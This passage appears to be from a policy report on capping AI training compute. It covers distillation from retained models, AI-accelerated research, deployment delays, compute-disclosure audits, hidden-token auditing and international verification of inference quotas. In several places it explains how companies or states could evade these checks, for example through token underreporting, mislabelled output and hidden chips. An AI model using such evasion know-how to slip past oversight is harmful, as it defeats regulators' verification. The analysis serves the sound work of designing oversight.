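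| Computation for training the student | Most tokens it can train on | Time to write them | Time if the developer keeps 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP (no approval needed) | 17 billion | 6 minutes | 9 hours |
| 10²³ FLOP (limit on further training) | 170 billion | 56 minutes | 4 days |
| 10²⁴ FLOP (the cap) | 1.7 trillion | 9 hours | 39 days |

The daily output assumed here is about twice Dean's estimate for OpenAI in 2024. At OpenAI's rate, writing the whole training set for a model at the cap would take about 20 hours. A teacher that needed ten times as much computation per token would take ten times as long. But the table shows the most teacher output a student could use. Developers usually pre-train a student on human text and add the teacher's answers only at the end.

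A volume quota therefore can't stop distillation unless it almost closes the service. A government would have to cut the quota to about a hundredth of its size, leaving some 10,000 instances, to make generating 170 billion carefully chosen tokens take a year instead of four days. Even that assumes the operator would turn away every customer and use all the instances for distillation. Customers can distil too. One business account running 1,000 agents at 50 tokens a second would collect 17 billion tokens in about four days.

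The operator may not need to generate training data specially, since it can save what the model writes for customers. The AI Futures Project proposes requiring companies to devote a minimum share of their computing to outside customers. It suggests that companies also agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside, and not to train on customer data or anything else they keep from serving customers. Without the first condition, a company could pay a customer to generate data with the company's model and send it back. The AI Futures Project also warns that companies might generate the data early and use it later. A government that announced a quota a year in advance would give them time to do so.

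These conditions limit how people use outputs, and the amount matters much less. They also have to cover a retained model that trains on its own answers. MIRI's draft sets no total for repeated runs, so a loop could stay just under the approval limit of 10²² FLOP in every round. After 1,160 rounds, the number AlphaGo Zero needed, it would have used about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twelve times the cap.

### Counting the teacher's training

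Aguirre's Keep the Future Human counts the compute used to train a teacher model as part of the training compute of any student distilled from it. A student of Grok 4 would therefore start at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If MIRI's cap used this definition, it would forbid training on the output of any retained model, because every retained model is above the cap. Under Aguirre's own limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, a student of Grok 4 would be legal, with about half the limit left for its own training.

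The definition also counts the computation used to prepare the data, which may limit the loop more than the student's training does. In the first row of the table, the student trains with 10²² FLOP, but a teacher that writes a hundred answers for each one kept uses about 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP. Three such rounds would pass 10²⁴ FLOP even if the teacher's original training were not counted. If only the student's training were counted, the total would be 3 × 10²² FLOP.

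The weak point is that the count stops wherever a human has significantly changed the input, so a company could hire people to edit the teacher's answers and claim that the count starts over. Genuinely editing a whole training set would be very slow, since just reading 17 billion tokens once at 250 words a minute would take about 400 working years. But a regulator would still have to decide how many edited words are significant. Aguirre also leaves out trial models that a human judged and discarded, so a developer could run many versions of each round and count only the best.

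Web text is another difficulty, because some of it now comes from chatbots, and pages that nobody edited would carry the training compute of the model that wrote them. Applied strictly with MIRI's cap, the rule might make almost any new model trained on recent web pages illegal. It would have to allow small amounts of machine-written text that a developer collected by accident. Enforcement would also depend on records, because regulators can't reliably tell from a student model's weights where its training data came from. Larsen and Dean's breakdown of a company's computing already includes the kind of record a regulator would need, since it lists customer work that feeds back into training as a separate item.

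### Models that do AI research

A retained model can also weaken a cap without supplying any training data. It can write code, run experiments and look for training methods that get more ability out of each FLOP. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and that about 30,000 agents were working at once, though it used its own models to rate who was leading. Anthropic's earlier *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, but more code doesn't necessarily mean more progress. According to *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026), OpenAI reported 3.1 days of agent work for every human working day among its research staff. The median researcher used inference worth more than $600 a day at the prices customers pay.

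The best outside check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data on released and unreleased models, training compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the main finding that, since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, have grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause this, and tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the present speed-up to AI.

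There are good reasons to think the true effect is smaller. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the tests, and falls to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies. The index consists largely of tasks with clear answers, so it may exaggerate the improvement in ordinary work. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR acknowledged that the growth rate before October 2025 may also have been unusually low. In informal polls, employees estimated that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers have to trust METR's judgement.

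AI isn't yet developing stronger models alone. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote, in a reply reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that METR had concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) reports that the early answer from InnovationEval, an Epoch AI test, is "no". But a cap can become less effective long before research is fully automatic, because AI only needs to speed up human researchers. Separately, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

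MIRI cites a threefold yearly gain from better training methods. If AI made that progress 1.9 times as fast, the yearly factor would be 3¹·⁹, or about 8. After one year, a training run at the cap would be equivalent to one using about 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP with the starting methods, instead of 3 × 10²⁴. A speed-up of 1.4 would give a factor of about 5, and a speed-up of 2.8 about 22. These rough figures assume that the speed-up METR measured applies fully to training methods and that a cap wouldn't slow research. The second assumption is doubtful, because researchers could no longer test their ideas in large training runs.

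A quota on total use would barely restrict this research. If the 30,000 agents each wrote 50 tokens a second on the model assumed earlier, they would need 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the full speed of about 300 H100s. If the model needed ten times as much compute and the chips were busy only a tenth of the time, they would need 30,000 H100s. The agents would still use less than a third of a limit set at 10²⁰ FLOP/s.

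### Waiting periods and limits on internal use

Anthropic has committed to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes the commitment in full. Anthropic calls it an experiment and a small first step. The delay could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), and Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that Amodei wants Congress to make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days.

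Häggström thinks 14 days is absurdly short. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that there would be six more generations of Claude between the start of runaway self-improvement and a critical level of ability. Six pauses of 14 days would total 84 days, while six pauses of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months. The real delay would be shorter, since researchers would keep using the previous model during each pause. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check the pause. Safety, security and alignment work is exempt, and the company decides which work qualifies.

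annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes a version that is easier to check. Before using a new model internally for anything except safety tests, a developer would send an auditor a hash, which is a short fingerprint of the exact weights, and then wait. The period would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, since some faults take longer to appear as models improve. The hash fixes the starting date, which answers part of Tech Trenches' objection. Blocking nearly all internal use also leaves less to argue about than blocking only research on capabilities.

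The AI Futures Project proposes a much longer lag, under which developers could use a model for AI research only if its training had finished at least about nine months earlier. The public would then usually get a model before its developer could use it for research, the reverse of what happens now. The project expects the lag to have the greatest effect if AI research accelerates sharply, so people who doubt that it will should find the rule easy to accept. Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public* would require the same order directly, by letting companies use only publicly released models for their own research.

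All these rules depend on companies continuing to produce stronger models, which a training cap is meant to prevent. A retained model gets older, but no stronger model replaces it. From nine months after the last large training run, the lag would permanently allow developers to use every retained model for research. Brinton's rule would never apply to a retained model, because such a model is already in public service.

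| Rule | What it blocks | Effect on a retained model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's waiting period | Research on capabilities for 14 days after training | None after 14 days |
| Amodei's proposal for a law | Use in building the next model for 60 to 90 days | None after three months |
| AI Futures Project's lag | Any AI research for about nine months | None after nine months |
| Brinton's rule | Research with unreleased models | None |
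| Allowance for internal research | Research beyond a set amount | Permanent, but only a very small allowance would slow research |
| Ceiling on ability | AI research with any model above a set level | Permanent |

A permanent ceiling therefore suits retained models best. The AI Futures Project mentions one as an alternative to its lag, but thinks a fixed ceiling within a single country would be feasible only if it were fairly high. An international cap could be lower because rival countries would face the same restriction. Auditors would have to inspect what a model was doing and decide whether it counted as AI research, which the project thinks they could learn to do with some practice. The project would ideally exempt testing, monitoring and safety research, but would drop those exemptions if companies used them to disguise other work.

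## Can inference be measured from a developer's own records?

Rules about how much a retained model runs, or what it works on, are useful only if somebody can see what the company's chips did. Within one country, the law could require developers to keep logs and admit auditors who can read them. At least one leading company might accept this, since Common Dreams reports that Dario Amodei's November outline for legislation would place independent evaluators inside AI companies with "employee-like access".

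### What companies record already

A company that sells access to a model keeps usage records so that it can bill its customers. Each request carries an API key, a secret string that identifies the customer's account. The company's servers check the key, run the model and log the account, the model version and the number of tokens read and written. The company multiplies these counts by its prices to produce the bill. The log also has to count the tokens of reasoning that customers never see, because customers pay for those too. *CoIn* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that these hidden tokens often outnumber visible ones by more than ten to one. It cites a test in which OpenAI's o3 used 111 million tokens on a set of puzzles, at a cost of $66,772.

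A second record comes from the scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to chips. It logs who started each job, which machines ran it and for how long. Engineers total this use in chip-hours, each equal to one chip reserved for one hour. Training runs and experiments appear in this log but not in the bills. The log doesn't show how many tokens each customer used, because one server handles many customers' requests together.

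An auditor can compare the chip-hours in the scheduler's records with the tokens in the usage log. On the model assumed earlier, which needs 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, an H100 at full speed could write 18 million tokens in an hour. If the scheduler shows 1,000 chip-hours and the usage log shows a billion tokens, the logged tokens account for only 5.6 per cent of what the chips could have written. Either the servers had few requests or the log is missing tokens. This comparison is loose, because if normal utilisation is anywhere between 10 and 30 per cent, a company running at 20 per cent could leave out half its tokens and still look normal. An auditor with a year of figures for the same servers could set a much narrower range.

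### Dean and Larsen's disclosure scheme

The proposal to move chips from research to customers works only if outsiders can check how a company divides its computing. Larsen and Dean call their method for this Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures. Their colleague Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly every plan for slowing AI, short of switching off the chips, needs something like it. Under almost any restriction, a company could cheat by doing the forbidden work on unmonitored chips.

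The company starts by logging every job on every chip it uses. Each entry has the chip-hours, the type of chip and the time window. The other fields depend on the type of work:

| Type of work | Who ran it | Model and tokens | Content | Links to other work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | Owner of the job | No field | Code and datasets | The agent that started the job, and any jobs and agents it started |
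| Customer use | API key or login | Both | Transcript, unless the customer's data is not kept | Whether the output feeds into training |
| Internal use | API key | Both | Transcript, with the same exception | Whether the output feeds into training, and any AI research jobs launched |
| Monitoring for misuse | Owner of the job | Both | Transcript, unless the monitored data is not kept | The jobs it monitors |

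The links matter because agents start jobs of their own. Without the links, a research project could appear in the log as an employee's chat with a model and an unrelated experiment.

The company then converts all its chip-hours into one unit, such as H100-equivalents. A GB300 counts as about 2.5 H100s when compared by arithmetic speed but about 25 when compared on agent work, so Larsen and Dean would require companies to publish the conversion ratios they use.

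Next, AI classifiers and human reviewers sort the jobs by whether they make AI more capable. Work that helps both capability and safety counts as capability work. Larsen and Dean admit that they can't sharply define capability work and that many cases are borderline. They think this is acceptable as long as a company can't use the other categories for work that greatly improves its models. The company also estimates its idle computing, including spare machines, downtime and new racks not yet in use.

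A report, published perhaps every two weeks, would give the overall split, the method behind it, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. It would also describe about 30 projects classified as something other than capability research, chosen at random in proportion to the computing they used. If a tenth of that computing were really capability research, a sample of 30 would include at least one such project 96 per cent of the time. If only a hundredth were, the chance would be 26 per cent per report. But the sample helps only if readers can recognise capability research from the descriptions, and the company probably knows best how to make it sound like something else.

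Finally, an outside auditor verifies the report. Lifland divides this job into checking that the computing the auditor can see matches the claimed split and checking that there is no other computing.

Larsen and Dean want false reports to have legal consequences. They suggest starting with the safety framework that California's law SB 53 requires from large AI developers, then moving to financial disclosures or a dedicated regulation. Executives might still lie, and employees might hide work from management. A company could also make its figures look better without lying, for example by moving research onto outside computing. But Larsen and Dean expect that a chief executive and board facing liability would check the figures carefully.

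### The 6 per cent estimate

Larsen and Dean don't think the basic scheme is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would be under great pressure to exploit its gaps. They argue that additional auditing could limit the error to about 6 per cent, even if a company tried hard to cheat.

The 6 per cent estimate comes from the proposal's own analysis of possible attacks and defences, not from the measured error of a working system. The researchers published the proposal relatively quickly, in mid-November 2026, because they considered the matter urgent, and nobody outside the project seems to have published a check of the figure since. A good test would be a trial at a real company in which a few insiders hid known amounts of computing and auditors tried to find them. Until somebody runs one, 6 per cent is a reasonable target for the design but very weak evidence of what auditors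 would achieve.

### Applying the scheme to one retained model

Auditors of a quota would have an easier job in one respect. They wouldn't have to judge whether a job made AI more capable, only whether it ran the retained model and how much computing it used. The log would need these fields:

- a hash of the weights that actually ran, since one product name may cover several models
- the type and number of chips, with start and end times
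- the tokens the model read for the first time, the tokens it recalled from stored context and the tokens it wrote, including hidden reasoning
- the company that operated the chips
- the account and, for an agent, the request that started it

The last field is necessary only if the rules also limit how many agents work together or how much computing goes into one task.

Larsen and Dean's log has no field for the model used in research jobs. Their purpose doesn't require one, since they count such jobs as research whichever model is involved. But a research job might load a retained model to write training data or grade another model's answers, and a quota based on the log would not count that use. Every job that loads the weights should therefore record the hash.

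Internal use should count against the quota at the same rate as customer use. Otherwise a company could move its own work outside the limit. To check customer use, an auditor could compare the company's log with invoices from a random sample of customers. Internal use is harder to check because no customer has records of it, so the auditor has to rely on scheduler records and interviews with staff. This makes a complete inventory of chips more important.

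Some business customers insist that the AI company keep none of their text, an arrangement known as zero data retention. This would hardly affect a quota on total use, because the company could still record token counts and hashes, which don't disclose what the customer wrote. But if customers had a larger allowance than AI researchers, an auditor would have to determine which kind of work the model was doing without reading the transcripts. To make this possible, the company could run an automatic classifier on each request and keep only the label. Alternatively, the regulator could count all unlogged work against the smaller allowance.

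### Cloud partners and modified copies

Developers also let cloud companies run their models and sell access to them. These partners use their own chips, so the developer's scheduler doesn't record the use, and the developer may know only how much money it receives. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue that companies that provide computing should have legal obligations of their own. For a quota, the simplest obligation would be that whoever operates the chips files the log, so that nobody counts the same use twice. The regulator would then add up the filings. If a developer reported 70,000 H100-equivalents for a retained model and two partners reported 20,000 each, each company would be below a quota of 100,000, but together they would exceed it by 10%.

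Changing a single weight in a model produces a completely different hash. A developer can adjust a model for one customer with a little extra training, or store its weights in fewer bits to save memory. Large developers may have thousands of such variants, and a rule that covered only the original hash would exempt all of them.

The rule should instead cover every model that started from the retained weights, and the company would register each variant with the hash of its parent. MIRI's draft would make the covered variants easier to define, because it bans further training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP. Any legal variant would therefore have had little extra training and could count as the same model. An auditor who suspected an unregistered variant could compare its weights with the original's, since light retraining leaves most of them nearly unchanged. A student model distilled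 from the retained model would not have similar weights, so it would need the separate rules on training data discussed earlier.

### Checking tokens that customers can't see

Researchers have studied how to check hidden reasoning token counts because customers worry about paying for reasoning that never happened. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) proposes that audits check whether the reported number is reasonable for the question and answer, and whether the hidden tokens contributed to the answer.

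CoIn does this without revealing the whole reasoning. The provider splits the reasoning into blocks and uses a model chosen by the auditor to convert every token and block into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then combines hashes of these lists, pair by pair, into one final hash, which it gives to the auditor. The auditor then picks tokens at random, and the provider has to supply their lists and enough of the other hashes to recompute the final one, so it can't invent tokens after the fact. Two small neural networks then estimate whether the chosen tokens fit their block and whether the block is relevant to the answer. The networks are meant to catch padding that the provider added before computing the hashes.

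Sun and colleagues tested CoIn on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1 about medicine, programming, mathematics and general questions, using 1,000 held-out examples from each of five datasets. They padded some of the reasoning with random words, repeated passages or text from other problems. The better version of CoIn caught up to 94.7 per cent of the padded examples when there were three times as many false tokens as real ones, but only 40.1 per cent when a tenth of the tokens were false.

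CoIn's network for judging whether a block is relevant to the answer also wrongly rejected about one genuine block in eight, partly because real reasoning includes digressions. An honest provider that fails the whole audit has to show the user the original text. The method works only if the provider cooperates.

*Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) introduces PALACE, which needs less cooperation from the provider than CoIn because it estimates the amount of hidden reasoning from the question and answer alone. Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Token Inflation* that a provider could evade three such audits, including CoIn and PALACE. They concluded that a reliable count has to depend on evidence the provider doesn't control, such as a third party repeating the computation.

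All of this work concerns providers that report too many tokens. Under a quota, a company would be tempted to report too few. CoIn's hash commits the provider to the tokens it submitted but can't reveal tokens it left out. An estimate like PALACE's could also detect underreporting, since an answer that normally takes 5,000 tokens of reasoning would look suspicious if the provider reported only 500. But the amount of reasoning varies so much between questions that the estimate would probably catch only large omissions.

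A stronger check is to make the company use the same log for billing and quota reports. It then couldn't charge for tokens it left out, and any tokens it invented would count against its quota. Financial auditors could also compare the log with revenue. This works best for customers who pay by the token and doesn't cover internal use, free users or people who pay a flat monthly fee.

### What published token volumes leave out

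AI companies sometimes announce how much text their models process, but these totals are a poor substitute for a log. Sam Altman's figure of 100 billion words a day for OpenAI is about 130 billion tokens, assuming four tokens for every three words, or about a fifteenth of Dean's estimate for 2024. The difference might come from text the models read, hidden reasoning, growth between the two dates or an error in the estimate, and Altman's statement isn't detailed enough to tell which.

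A useful total would have to separate tokens read from tokens written, and fresh input from stored context. Otherwise two companies doing the same work could announce very different volumes. The total would also need to be broken down by model, because a quota applies only to retained models, and to include internal use and use through cloud partners. Companies choose what to announce to customers and investors and have little reason to add these details.

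### How far below the quota is safe?

Suppose the quota on a retained model is 100,000 H100-equivalents and the company's reported figure is always within 6 per cent of the true one. A company using the full 100,000 could then report 94,000, so an auditor can confirm compliance only if the report is 94,000 or less. A report above 106,000 proves a violation, and for anything in between the auditor can't tell.

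The auditor needs a wider margin if 6 per cent is a typical error rather than the largest possible one. If errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 6 per cent, a margin of about 10 per cent gives 95 per cent confidence, so the highest safe figure is about 90,000.

The 6 per cent could also be a share of all of a company's computing, which is the total that Larsen and Dean's reports divide up, and this reading matters much more. A company with a million H100-equivalents could then have 60,000 of them doing something other than what it reported, and all 60,000 might be running the retained model. In general, if the company has *C* H100-equivalents and the quota is *Q*, the highest safe figure is *Q* − 0.06*C*.

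| What the 6 per cent means | Highest report an auditor can call compliant |
|---|---|
| Largest possible error in the model's own figure | 94,000 |
| Standard deviation of the model's own figure, with 95 per cent confidence | 90,000 |
| Largest possible error as a share of a company with 500,000 H100-equivalents | 70,000 |
| The same, with 1 million | 40,000 |
| The same, with 2 million | None |

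If a company has more than about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, even a report of zero wouldn't prove that it had stayed within the quota. The audit would have to be much more accurate for the largest companies than for small ones, or the quota would have to be larger.

Averaging a year's 26 two-week reports would be about five times as accurate as using one report, if their errors were random and independent. A server that never appears in the log causes the same error in every report, so averaging wouldn't reduce it. A two-week average can also hide short bursts, so the auditor would have to check a limit on FLOP/s against the time windows in the log.

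## Could rival states verify each other's inference limits?

A government can take a company in its own country to court for filing a false log, but it has no such power over a company in a rival country, whose government may have helped to falsify the log. Neither side currently has the right to carry out inspections in the other's country. According to IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, it is nearly impossible to verify who uses American chips, and for what, once they are inside China. Verifying a quota would take both a treaty that admits foreign inspectors and methods that work even if the host government tries to cheat.

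### Why running copies is harder to check than training

Based on Epoch AI's compute estimate, training Grok 4 would take 100,000 H100s about two months. The chips have to exchange results constantly over fast links, so they would normally sit in one place and draw about 100 megawatts. An inspector would therefore have weeks to find a very large building. Splitting the training across separate sites is difficult, and according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the largest successful run of this kind reached only about 0.1 per cent of frontier scale.

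Running a finished model takes much less hardware than training one. At eight bits per weight, a model with a trillion parameters takes up one terabyte, which fits in the memory of thirteen H100s, or two ordinary servers. Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster that MIRI's draft leaves unmonitored, would need two years to train a model at the cap, but they could start running the trillion-parameter model on the first day. If it used 100 billion of its parameters for each token, they could run about 160 instances at 10 per cent utilisation. A state with 625 such clusters would have 10,000 H100s, a tenth of a quota of 100,000, and inspectors would have no reason to visit any of the clusters.

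Inspectors can also check a training cap largely one site at a time. If no site has run a job above 10²⁴ FLOP, and the sites aren't pooling their work, nobody has broken the cap. An inference quota limits total use, so inspectors have to add up the use at every site that runs the retained model, and missing one site makes the total wrong. They also can't tell from the equipment which kind of model a site is running, because the same chips and software can serve a small permitted model or a large retained one.

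Two facts make verification easier. Dangers such as mass persuasion and job losses grow with the number of instances, so a small breach does little harm. A service with millions of customers also can't stay secret for long, so hidden use would mostly be by the state itself, for research, cyberattacks or intelligence work, for example.

### What a verifier has to establish

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the problem in two. A verifier has to check that the work a state declares took place as declared, and that the state did no other work, whether on chips the verifier knows about or on hidden ones. For a quota, the verifier has to check whether the declared model wrote the declared text, what else the declared chips did, and whether the state has undeclared chips.

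Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of evidence: security features inside chips, taps on network cables, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They think a full version of any one layer could verify compliance by itself, but they expect that states could get around the three technical layers until researchers solve a list of open problems. Their study, a RAND working paper that had not been formally peer reviewed, covers activities that use thousands of chips for several months. That includes a large public service built on a retained model, but not a few servers in an office.

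### Registers and inspections

A chip register lists every AI chip, its owner and its location. Inspectors visit the declared sites, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends following chips from the factory rather than searching for secret data centres, because few companies can make the chips. TSMC of Taiwan makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips, according to a UN brief (2025). Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, so most of the register would be easy to fill in.

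If the limit is a quota, the register puts an upper bound on how much inference a site can run. For example, a site with 50,000 H100s can't run more than 5 million instances of the 100-billion-parameter model assumed earlier. But the register doesn't show which model the chips run, or for how many hours.

Scher and Thiergart think inspections could begin immediately if states granted access. Later, chips could report their own location. A server would send a chip a message and time the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within one millisecond means the chip is at most 150 kilometres away. Each chip would sign its reply with a secret key. Anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else, so the chips would have to resist tampering.

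### Network traffic and power use

MIRI's draft would let inspectors limit the bandwidth between chips, because training needs far more of it than inference. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, an essay on verifying inference, says the cables that carry training traffic between racks (cabinets of servers) run at about 400 gigabytes a second. Inference sends mostly text. Google processed 480 trillion tokens a month in late 2025 with roughly 3 million H100-equivalents, so an average rack of 100 handled about 6,000 tokens, or some 25 kilobytes, a second. The essay therefore suggests a limit of 100 kilobytes a second per rack, and judges that governments could securely impose one within a year.

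Such a bandwidth limit would make large-scale training much harder, though training methods that need less communication could make it less effective. It would do little to enforce a quota, because a retained model and a permitted one both send text. At four bytes a token, 100 kilobytes a second is enough for 500 instances that each write 50 tokens a second.

Power use helps more, because it limits how many chips a site can run. A site uses about a kilowatt per H100-equivalent, so a site drawing 30 megawatts can't be running 100,000 of them. It is much harder to tell from power readings which job the chips are doing. Scher and Thiergart expect this to be difficult if a state is trying to deceive the verifier, but think it may be feasible if the verifier gets temporary access to the code and can record what each kind of job looks like in the readings.

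### Reports from chips and from people

Chips could in principle report exactly the information needed to check compliance with a quota, and some of the technology is already on sale. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* describes how a chip can prove to an outsider that it is genuine and has the latest security updates. Confidential computing, which runs a program in a sealed part of the chip, also lets an outsider verify which code is running there. For a treaty, the chip would also have to report the hash of the model's weights. Baker and colleagues think on-chip verification could eventually leave the smallest margin of error. But they see severe security problems, since a state might not trust its rival's chip suppliers, and states might have to replace chips that are not secure enough.

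People can report things that no device measures, including a copy of the weights in an undeclared building. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors who work alongside staff and question them could make it extremely difficult to hide an unapproved training run. That is persuasive for training, which takes a large team, but less so for inference, since a handful of engineers can set up a few servers. Baker and colleagues regard whistleblower programmes as nearly ready, but the programmes' success would depend on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. Intelligence agencies can investigate without the other state's permission, but their estimates are imprecise. The AI Frontiers essay puts their median error for hidden military assets, such as tanks and warheads, at 15 per cent.

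| Method | What it can establish about inference | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Register and inspections | The most that declared chips could run | Could start once states grant access |
| Limits on traffic between racks | That large-scale training is unlikely, but not which model is running | About a year |
| Power meters | The most that a site could be running | Meters exist, but interpreting the readings is an open problem |
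| Re-running declared work | That the declared model wrote the declared text | Prototypes |
| On-chip reporting | Which code, and perhaps which weights, a chip ran | Partly on sale, but not secure against a state |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Whatever staff know, including hidden copies | Nearly ready, with unknown reliability |
| National intelligence | Hidden sites and plans | In use, with large errors |

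### Running the declared work again

Re-running a sample of the declared work is the most direct check on which model produced a text. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, and only three include it. The operator declares the model, its settings and the random numbers used to choose among likely tokens. Taps on the cables then record a hash of everything that enters or leaves the data centre, as *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes. Later, the verifier picks some requests at random and asks for the original data. The operator can't hand over a different text, because its hash wouldn't match. A separate cluster runs the declared model on the same input, and the verifier compares the result with the text that left the data centre.

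Cankaya (2026) estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that taps at the edge of a data centre would cost less than 0.01 per cent of the price of the site, though tapping the traffic inside it would be harder. The cluster that re-runs the work is a bigger obstacle. It handles the operator's weights and the customers' text, so both sides have to trust that it won't leak them, which Scher and Thiergart call a tall order.

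Honest operators' results also won't match the re-run exactly, because computers round numbers. The standard 16-bit format can't represent 2,049, so 2,048 + 1 comes out as 2,048. Adding 2,048, 1 and −2,048 in that order gives 0, but adding 2,048, −2,048 and then 1 gives 1. Chips split long sums into parts and combine them in an order that depends on the type of chip, the software and the number of requests in the batch. The resulting differences usually change only the last digits of the scores a model gives to possible next tokens, but occasionally two tokens are almost tied and the rounding determines which one the model chooses.

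A single different token can change the rest of an answer. The verifier therefore gives the model the original text up to each point and checks only the next token, so a near-tie between two possible tokens causes at most one mismatch.

### Setting the tolerance

The verifier has to decide how many differing tokens to accept in an answer. According to *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, prototypes treat a difference of about 1 per cent as normal. The table applies this to an answer of 1,000 tokens, assuming that an honest answer differs in 1 per cent of tokens on average and that the differences are independent. The third column assumes a slightly altered model whose answers differ in 3 per cent of tokens, and the last assumes an entirely different model whose answers differ in 30 per cent. The rates are calculated from these assumptions, not measured in tests.

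| Verifier objects above | False alarms (honest answers) | Altered model caught | Different model caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 differences | 4.8% | 99.8% | nearly 100% |
| 20 differences | 0.15% | 97% | nearly 100% |
| 25 differences | 0.0015% | 80% | nearly 100% |

An operator who passed off a retained model's work as a smaller model's would fall in the last column and almost certainly fail. False alarms are a bigger problem. A verifier who checked a million honest answers with a limit of 20 differences would wrongly object to about 1,500. Longer samples solve most of this problem. Over 10,000 tokens, an honest operator would have about 100 differences and the slightly altered model about 300, so with a limit of 200, false alarms and missed detections would both be extremely rare.

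In practice the differences won't be independent, because a new chip or a software update can raise their number in every answer at once. The verifier would therefore have to measure the normal rate separately for each type of chip. An operator who keeps unexplained output within the tolerance will still pass, so re-running can limit that output to about 1 per cent of the traffic but can't remove it.

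If an operator mislabels one answer in a thousand, a random sample of 3,000 answers has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one mislabelled answer. Regenerating 3,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each takes 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP on the assumed model, or ten minutes on one fully used H100, plus the time to process the prompts. Checking declared answers therefore takes little compute, even for a very large service.

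### What else were the chips doing?

A perfect match shows that the declared model wrote the declared text, but the same chips may also have run a retained model on undeclared work. Scher and Thiergart suggest compute accounting, in which a state shows that its declared jobs leave too few chip-hours for a violation. Both this method and comparing chip-hours with usage logs are imprecise for inference, because the chips are usually far from fully busy. The essay on slowing training aims for a check that accounts for more than 95 per cent of the computing. No prototype had reached that level when the essay was written, though a later note calls such checks feasible and predicts prototypes within months.

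Checking memory may suit a quota better, because a chip needs a model's weights in nearby memory to run it. The verifier tells the site to fill its spare memory with random-looking data, then asks for pieces of it without warning. A site that had deleted the data to make room for something else couldn't regenerate the pieces quickly enough.

To rule out hidden training, the essay calls for this kind of check to cover more than 99.99 per cent of memory, which may not be practical. Ruling out a hidden copy of a large model is much easier. A rack of 100 Nvidia B100 chips has 19.2 terabytes of memory, and a trillion-parameter model takes up about 5 per cent of that, so a check covering 95 per cent would leave no room for a complete copy. For a 100-billion-parameter model, the check would have to cover 99.5 per cent.

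### The chips that nobody can find

Every method so far except whistleblowers and intelligence works only on chips that the verifier has already located. The AI Futures Project's Plan A is a scenario in which the United States and China jointly regulate AI. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who wrote some of the plan's text, the project estimates that the two governments could locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips. Most of these are in giant data centres that are hard to hide, and customer records from companies such as Nvidia and TSMC would lead to the rest.

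Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million AI chips worldwide, from data up to the end of 2025. The missing 1.5 per cent would be about 300,000 H100-equivalents, three times a quota of 100,000. The total, which Epoch AI estimates tripled during 2025, has grown since. Epoch AI also estimates that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year. If that growth continued through 2026, the stock would pass 50 million by the end of the year, and 1.5 per cent of it would be about 800,000. The table converts these amounts into instances of the assumed model at 50 tokens a second.

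| Unlocated chips | H100-equivalents | Instances at 10% utilisation | Instances, fully busy |
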